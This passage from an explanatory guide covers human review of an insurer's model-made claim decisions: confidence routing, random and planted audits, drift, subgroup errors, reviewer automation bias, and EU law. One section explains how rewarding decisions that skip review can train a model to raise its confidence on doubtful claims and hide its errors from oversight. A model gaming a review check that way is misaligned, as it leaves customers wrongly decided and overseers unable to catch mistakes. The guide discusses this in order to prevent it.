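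The usefulness of confidence also depends on the kind of task. *Does Confidence-Gating Work?*, a forum post about a study of 2,004 decisions by Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, found that confidence was a meaningful signal on structured question answering but of little value on software problems from SWE-bench Verified. The study tested whether an agent can identify decisions for human review "by reporting low confidence", so its results concern stated confidence, not token probabilities. According to the post, the exact figures may not hold for other models and tasks, but the difference between tasks is a more reliable finding.

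This is a reason not to assume that results from question answering apply to other kinds of work. Sorting a claim into three groups resembles answering a multiple-choice question, but reconstructing what happened from forty pages of correspondence may be closer to the software tasks. The insurer should test claims that need this kind of reconstruction separately.

### Auditing the decisions that nobody flagged

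After release, the insurer no longer knows the correct decision on every claim. Reviewers see only the claims that the routing sends them, so the insurer learns of an error that the routing missed only if a customer complains, and customers who were paid too much rarely complain.

Suppose the insurer handles 10,000 claims in a month, and its reviewers check 1,500 of the decisions and find 700 errors. They would have found the same 700 whether the other 8,500 decisions contained 80 errors or 800, so this count can't show how many errors the routing missed.

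To estimate how many errors the routing missed, the insurer can draw claims at random from the 8,500 and have a person decide them. If an audit of 300 finds 28 wrong decisions, the estimated error rate is 9.3%, or about 790 errors among the 8,500. By that estimate, the routing caught around 47% of all errors. Because the audit is small, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 6.5% to 13.2%, which puts the share of errors caught between 38% and 56%.

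An audit that finds no errors doesn't prove that there are none. If the true error rate is $e$, the chance of finding no errors in 300 random decisions is $(1-e)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-e)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad e = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01 .$$

Finding no errors in 300 audited decisions puts the upper bound on the error rate near 1%, which still allows about 85 errors among the 8,500 decisions. For other sample sizes with no errors, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of decisions audited. To lower it to 0.1%, the insurer would have to audit about 3,000 decisions without finding an error.

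The insurer may want to audit a larger share of the decisions where an error would be expensive, but it then has to weight the results. Suppose the 8,500 decisions are 8,000 payments and 500 refusals, and the audit finds 10 errors in 200 payments and 20 in 100 refusals. The weighted estimate is 5% of 8,000 plus 20% of 500, or 500 errors. Treating the audit as a single sample, with 30 errors in 300 decisions, would give 850.

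The insurer has to draw claims at random within each group. If the person in charge picks claims that look interesting, the insurer can't estimate the error rate from them. It also helps to mix the audited claims into the ordinary review queue, so that reviewers don't assume they are probably fine. Alves and Vermeersch likewise recommend that people review some high-confidence answers, to detect changes and to collect labels for retraining.

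### Planted cases

A random audit will rarely include an unusual type of claim. To test for a known weakness, the insurer can add invented or old claims whose correct decisions it knows. For example, if the policy has stopped covering slow leaks, the insurer could add 40 slow-leak claims. If the model approves 38 and the routing flags only 3 of those approvals for review, the insurer has found a serious problem that the audit might have missed for months.

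The insurer can also plant wrong decisions directly in the review queue to test the reviewers. Together, these tests show whether errors get through because the routing doesn't flag them or because the reviewers approve them.

Planted cases can't show how common an error is, because the insurer chose how many to plant. They also tend to be tidier than real claims, and they test only for problems that someone has already thought of. The insurer should replace the planted cases regularly and make sure none of them leads to a real payment.

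### Watching for drift

The insurer can use the scores to detect some changes before anyone labels a claim. It can compare each week's distribution with the test period's, including the share of claims below the threshold, the typical margin, the retained mass and the share on which the verifier disagrees. If 15% of claims usually go to a person and 1,000 claims arrive each week, chance alone will usually keep the weekly share between about 13% and 17%, so the insurer should look for the cause if the share reaches 22%.

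When Alves and Vermeersch moved their classifier to the six new datasets with a fixed threshold of 0.5, the error rate among the accepted answers rose from 5% to 12%. Their figures also imply that the share of accepted answers fell from about 65% to 47%. An operator could have seen that drop without any labels, and would then have had good reason to check the error rate.

The scores can also stay the same while the errors increase, for example if the prompt still contains last year's policy. Only an audit or a planted case would reveal this.

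The insurer can check whether the model itself has changed by running the same few hundred claims every day. In *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (2026), Jev changed 5 of 1,080 decisions after one day, although the service returned the same version number throughout. But it also changed 1 of 420 decisions in a separate repeat test, so the changes after a day may have been ordinary noise. To recognise an unusual rate of change, the insurer first needs to measure how often the model's decisions normally change between runs.

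The same paper describes a simpler risk with Laya, another model that returns decisions with probabilities. Laya's "confidence" field is based on entropy and differed from the highest probability by 0.30 on average. An insurer that switched from the highest probability to this field without resetting its threshold would send a very different set of claims to review. Comparing the score distributions before and after the switch would reveal the mistake.

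### Results for each group

The average error rate can be acceptable even when the routing fails for one group of customers. Suppose the error rate among unreviewed decisions is 3% for most customers but 15% for the tenth of customers who write in a second language. The overall rate is then 4.2%, which might meet the insurer's limit. The routing can miss these customers' errors because the model may misread their letters without becoming less confident.

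Alves and Vermeersch's results show how a large group can dominate the average. Their classifier had an AUROC of 0.88 on a test in which 98.5% of the questions came with a passage. On the 164 questions without one, its AUROC was only 0.62, and the 95% confidence interval had a lower bound of 0.53.

The insurer should therefore report the share of claims reviewed, the error rate among unreviewed decisions and the share of errors caught for each type of claim, each answer and each group of customers it has reason to worry about. A random audit of 300 decisions would include only about 30 from a group that makes up a tenth of the total. Even if the audit found no errors in those 30, the group's error rate could still be as high as 9.5%. The insurer needs a larger separate sample from each small group, or several months of audits combined, before it can conclude that the routing works for that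 group.

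## What a score may decide, and what the reviewer needs

Even if the routing has passed all these tests, the insurer still has to decide what its software may do with a claim that has a probability of 0.97 for "pay". A high probability is evidence that a payment is right, and a low one is a reason for a person to look, but the authority to pay comes from the law and the insurer's rules about who may settle which claims.

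A very probable decision can be wrong. It can also be correct under the policy but forbidden, for example because a court has frozen the customer's assets. And the system shouldn't decide some cases at all. A letter from a customer threatening to sue belongs with the legal department, but the model will still divide its probability among "pay", "refuse" and "ask for documents", and it may give one of them 0.98. Raising the threshold to 0.99 doesn't help with a forbidden payment or a misdirected letter, and it doesn't catch every wrong decision.

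### Two confident models and a false invoice

In another water damage claim, the policy covers sudden bursts and excludes slow leaks. The customer's pipe had been leaking for months, but the customer altered the plumber's invoice to describe a burst on a particular day.

| Signal | Result |
|---|---|
| First model's probabilities for pay, refuse and documents | 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 |
| Logit margin | 3.88 |
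| Entropy | 0.15 nats |
| Verifier's probability for "pay" | 0.98 |
| Answers with the options in three orders | Pay each time |
| Answers after ten chains of reasoning | Pay each time |

The payment is wrong only because the invoice isn't genuine. Every signal looks safe, neither model misread the file, and a careful claims handler with the same file would pay too.

A better signal of the same kind would not help, because every signal in the table is computed from the text of the file. Two claims with identical files get the same signals, apart from rounding and random sampling, even if one invoice is genuine and the other is false. If one in 50 such files contains a false invoice, any threshold that sends it to a person also sends the other 49. A model that accepts all 50 with 98% confidence is well calibrated on these files, since it is right about 49 of them.

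Finding the false invoice requires information from outside the file, which someone could get by calling the plumber. The insurer can require that call for every invoice above a certain amount and for a random sample of the smaller ones, regardless of the probabilities.

### Errors that can leave every signal looking safe

The same limit applies to several other kinds of error.

| Problem | Why the signals can look safe | What could reveal it |
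|---|---|---|
| The file leaves out that the home stood empty for three months | The models assess the claim as written | A fixed list of facts required for each type of claim |
| The prompt contains last year's policy | Both models apply the wrong rule correctly | Comparing the prompt with the current policy; planted cases |
| All the models make the same mistake | Their agreement looks like confirmation | Random audits by people |
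| The claim is unlike any that the insurer has tested | The model still divides its probability among the usual answers | A list of tested claim types, with all others going to a person |

These problems sometimes affect the signals. A missing photograph, for example, may raise the probability of "ask for documents". But a high probability for "pay" doesn't rule out any of these problems. A second model's agreement doesn't either, because leading models share many of their errors.

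Unfamiliar claims can also get high probabilities, just as random noise did from the network for handwritten digits. Softmax uses only the differences between logits, so if all the logits were lower by the same amount on such claims, the probabilities would not change.

A high probability also doesn't show that experts would agree with each other. Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, asked the open model Qwen3-14B to predict reviewers' scores for research papers. The model put a probability close to 1 on a single score, although human reviewers often disagree about a paper's score.

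They also point out that the usual guarantee of conformal prediction assumes each case has one correct answer. For cases with several human labels, they use a version that counts every label, but its guarantee is weaker because the allowed error rate is $2\alpha$ instead of $\alpha$. For leaks that the policy wording doesn't settle, an insurer that chose $\alpha = 0.10$ would be guaranteed only 80% coverage, though coverage in practice is often closer to 90%.

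### Why a score loses value when training raises it

The model's probability is useful for review because it tends to be lower on wrong decisions. That can change if someone trains the model to produce higher probabilities.

The insurer could correct the probabilities by fitting a calibration temperature if training scaled the logits of every claim by the same factor, but training usually changes a model most where the reward is largest. Suppose the insurer rewards its model whenever a decision gets through without review. Raising the probability of a claim that already passes the threshold earns no extra reward, so training raises the probabilities of the doubtful claims. Of the 1,000 old claims, 150 had a probability below 0.70, and 70 of those decisions were wrong. If training moved all 150 above 0.90 without correcting any of the decisions, the 70 errors would be mixed in with the safest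 claims, and recalibrating the probability could not separate them again.

A reward based on the Brier score penalises a wrong decision by 0.98 if the model's confidence was 0.99, but by only 0.36 if it was 0.60, so it discourages confident mistakes. But training this way depends on accurate labels. If the old claims include false invoices that nobody discovered, training will reward high confidence in paying them.

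Choosing between prompts can have the same effect as training. If a team tries 20 prompts and keeps the one that sends the fewest claims to reviewers, that prompt may make the model more accurate or only more confident. The team can find out which by comparing the prompts' error rates on labelled claims that it didn't use to choose between them. For the same reason, if the insurer sets a target for the share of claims that skip review, it should also set one for the error rate in the audits.

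### Should a score be able to cancel a review?

Since the signals can miss expensive errors, the insurer will want a person to check some claims whatever their scores. Its rules might require this for every refusal, every claim involving an injury and every payment above 1,000. The insurer could use either of two policies to combine these mandatory reviews with the scores. Under the first, scores may only add reviews. A small payment with a low probability goes to a person, and a refusal still goes to a person even if its probability is high. Under the second, scores may also cancel mandatory reviews, but only within a class of claims that the insurer regularly audits.

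The best argument for letting a score add reviews but never remove them is that this limits the harm a bad score can do. If the probabilities become useless after an update, reviewers waste time on the wrong small claims, but they still see every refusal and every large payment. The main drawback is that reviewers check many decisions that are almost certainly right.

Suppose 2,000 payments a month are above 1,000, and the scores mark 1,200 of them as low risk. Earlier reviews found that 1% of these 1,200 were wrong. A review costs 4, a wrong payment of this size costs 200, and reviewers make mistakes on 0.5% of such clear claims. The 1% error rate is below the cost rule's threshold of 4/200 + 0.005, or 2.5%, so reviewing these payments costs more than it saves.

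Under the second policy, the insurer would keep a random audit of 100 of these payments and let the other 1,100 take effect. It would save

$$1{,}100 \times (4 + 0.005 \times 200 - 0.01 \times 200) = 3{,}300$$

a month, and its reviewers could spend the time on more doubtful claims. This is the best argument for letting scores cancel reviews, and it gets stronger as the model improves.

The main drawback is that the insurer now depends on the scores to protect it from expensive errors. If the error rate among these payments rises to 5%, the insurer loses 5,500 a month by the same calculation. The audit would probably detect the change quickly. If the insurer investigates whenever it finds four or more errors among the 100, it has a 74% chance of noticing in the first month, and only a 2% chance of a false alarm in a month when the error rate is still 1%. But an auditor who has only the file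 will approve the false invoice, so some audits have to include outside checks.

The insurer should probably start by letting scores add reviews but not cancel them. Its reviewers would then see every large payment, including those the model is most confident about, which gives the insurer the labels it needs to judge whether scores can safely cancel reviews for a class of decisions. It could then allow this for one class at a time, and return to full review whenever an audit fails. The case for cancelling reviews is weakest for refusals, where a mistake harms the customer.

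### How a displayed answer changes the reviewer's decision

The cost rule uses the share of reviewed claims that reviewers get wrong. That share depends partly on what they see on the screen.

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested this with photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. The researchers recruited 198 people online and asked them whether each of 80 photographs contained an animal. An image model had deferred all 80 to a person because it was too uncertain, and the researchers chose them so that its prediction was right for half. Each participant saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a notice that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, and 20 with both. The first row below gives the published accuracies, and the second gives approximate figures calculated from the published averages.

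| | No deferral notice | Deferral notice |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction hidden | 58.4% | 61.9% |
| Prediction shown | About 56.5% | About 59% |

The notice helped participants, possibly because they concentrated harder when they expected a difficult photograph, but the prediction hurt their performance. When they saw only the prediction, their accuracy rose by 5.1 percentage points on photographs the model had right, but fell by 8.7 points, to 41.9% (worse than guessing), on those it had wrong.

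These two figures show when displaying an answer would pay off. If the model is right on a share $q$ of the cases that reach the reviewer, showing its prediction changes the reviewer's accuracy by

$$5.1\,q - 8.7\,(1-q)$$

percentage points, which is positive only if $q$ is above 0.63. Of the insurer's 150 claims with a probability below 0.70, the model got 80 right, or 53%, so on these figures its reviewers would do slightly better without seeing its answers. In a mandatory review of large payments, where the model might be right 98% of the time, showing the answer would raise average accuracy. But the insurer requires that review in order to catch the other 2%, and those are the decisions on which the displayed answer does harm. The exact break-even point would be different for trained claims handlers.

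Even without seeing the model's predictions, participants tended to fail on the same photographs as the model. They were right on 66.3% of the photographs that the model had right and only 50.5% of those it had wrong. In the original wildlife project, individual volunteers had been right on about 96% of photographs. The groups and the selection of photographs differ, but the contrast suggests that reviewers' error rate on ordinary claims could underestimate their error rate on the harder claims they are sent. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results will hold for other tasks or for experts.

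In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) report a later medical experiment that found a drawback of the deferral notice. They asked 259 clinicians to decide how to treat patients with acute breathing failure, based on 45 real cases. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, each with its own treatment. Every clinician decided three cases alone and then six with a prediction model, which was not a language model. One randomly chosen group saw all of the model's predictions. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of each wrong prediction. The table covers only the conditions whose predictions the system would withhold.

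| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld, with a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions removed nearly all the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the deferral notice as a sign that the condition was absent, or that the conditions with visible predictions came to mind more easily. Every clinician in this group had to confirm beforehand that a deferral did not indicate whether the condition was present. In an exploratory comparison, missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had.

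The cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could explain part of the difference from the first column. The study also used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, hiding every wrong one and only a few correct ones. No confidence score could match that, so a real system would probably help less.

The two experiments are compatible because the reviewers faced different tasks. In the wildlife study, each photograph had one question, and the prediction was either visible or hidden. The clinicians had to fill a gap among several visible predictions. An insurer would create the same gap if its screen showed "pay" for a damaged carpet and a ruined cupboard but only a deferral notice for a broken laptop, and a reviewer might then overlook the laptop.

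### Confident wording and stated confidence

A language model can also influence the reviewer through its wording. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied on answers containing expressions of certainty 65% of the time on average. It multiplied people's reliance by each model's rate of overconfident answers to estimate the risk of relying on a wrong answer, which was nearly 10% for GPT-4o and 40% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. These estimates assume that people rely equally on right and wrong answers when the wording is equally confident, but a reviewer who knows the policy well should rely less on the wrong ones.

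A model's stated confidence may not help a reviewer much. In *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025), language models judged research papers from their abstracts, and differences in their stated confidence did not meaningfully predict their accuracy. *PRAIB* (2026) compared models' confidence in their reviews of conference papers with that of human reviewers of the same papers. Every model had a higher average confidence than the human median, whatever the prompt. The paper calls this overconfidence, although higher confidence would be justified if a model was right more often than people. It is more worrying for a reviewer that the stated confidence also depended partly on how the prompt was written. A Qwen model exceeded the human median by 1.12 to 1.15 points with a short set of guidelines, but by only 0.86 on one of the two conferences with a longer prompt.

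### The review screen

These results suggest the following order for the insurer's screen.

1. The reviewer first sees the customer's claim, the documents and the relevant part of the current policy, without the model's answer, explanation or probability.
2. A notice says that the claim needs a full decision by a person. It lists every item to decide in the same way, so that no item looks less important because the model gave no answer for it. The notice is the same for all claims in the queue, including audited ones, since otherwise reviewers could tell which claims the model found doubtful.
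3. The screen lists missing documents and any checks outside the file, such as confirming the invoice with the plumber.
4. The reviewer records a decision and a short reason.
5. Only then does the screen show the model's answer and, if it differs, the verifier's. The reviewer can change the decision, and the system stores both versions.

Storing both versions lets the insurer measure how the model influences its reviewers. If reviewers change 40 decisions in a month after seeing the model's answer, a senior colleague can check how many of the changes corrected a mistake and how many introduced one. If more changes introduced mistakes than corrected them, the insurer should drop the fifth step.

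The screen should leave out the raw probability and the model's stated confidence. Reviewers could interpret a bare 0.60 in several ways, and a confident phrase from the model could be even more ambiguous. If reviewers want to know how reliable the model is on such claims, the insurer can give them a measured frequency after they have decided, such as "the model was right on 58 of 100 earlier claims with this score".

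Reviewers take longer to decide before seeing the model's answer than to approve an answer on the screen, so each review costs more. For a narrow check, such as whether the amount in a payment notice matches the invoice, it makes sense to show the model's figure next to the document immediately. Showing answers may also help in harder cases, as it did in the study of human and AI complementarity from the previous section. None of these experiments tested the five steps together. The insurer can test them by giving half of its reviewers this screen and the other half a screen that shows the model's answer immediately, then comparing how many planted errors each group catches and how long they take.

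Whatever the screen shows them, reviewers need enough time to read the file, access to the people who issued the documents, and the right to overrule the model without having to justify themselves more than when they agree with it.

### What European law requires

Some of these choices are also legal questions. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI systems, has rules on human oversight that apply only to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current version of these rules. Annex III of the Act lists one group of high-risk systems, and the insurer has to check whether its claims model falls under it.

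Under the EU AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, overrule or ignore that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. These requirements fit the advice to let reviewers overrule the model freely, but the Act doesn't specify whether a screen should show the model's answer first.

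Awareness may not be enough. The clinicians in the medical experiment confirmed they knew that a deferral wasn't an opinion either way, but they still missed more treatments after one. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates too much on the companies that provide AI systems, and so doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. An insurer that bought a compliant system could still give its reviewers a badly designed screen and only two minutes for each claim.

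These duties do not apply yet. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk systems in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of the product rules in Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. For most systems already in use before the relevant date, the Act applies only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

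The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, already applies. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A refusal of a large claim that takes effect without any person could well be such a decision. In the wording that the EU's highest court quoted in 2023, Article 22 allows these decisions in three situations:

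- The decision is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights.
- The person has given explicit consent.

When a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person must at least be able to give their own view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits apply to using health data, which matters for claims that include medical reports. Sending only doubtful claims to a reviewer doesn't meet these requirements by itself, because a customer whose claim was refused with high confidence has the same right to ask for a person. The insurer should check the current text of Article 22, since it may have changed after 2023.

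The ruling of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in *Case C‑634/21* (2023) also shows that a company may not escape Article 22 by calling its output only a score. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency what information it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the details secret and argued that its business partners made the actual decisions.

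According to the national court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The CJEU held that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the decision properly, because the agency could say that it hadn't made a decision, and the bank generally wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

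The closest parallel at the insurer would be a fraud score from another company. If the insurer's claims handlers refuse nearly every claim with a high fraud score, calculating that score may count as an automated decision, even though a person signs each refusal. The model's probability for its own answer is different because it doesn't predict anything about the customer. The judgment also didn't deal with scores that a company uses only to assign work to its staff. But the court considered how much a score determined the outcome in practice, and the same reasoning could apply to a reviewer who approves whatever the model proposes. The insurer would be in a better position if its records showed that reviewers decided before seeing the model's answer and regularly reached a different one.
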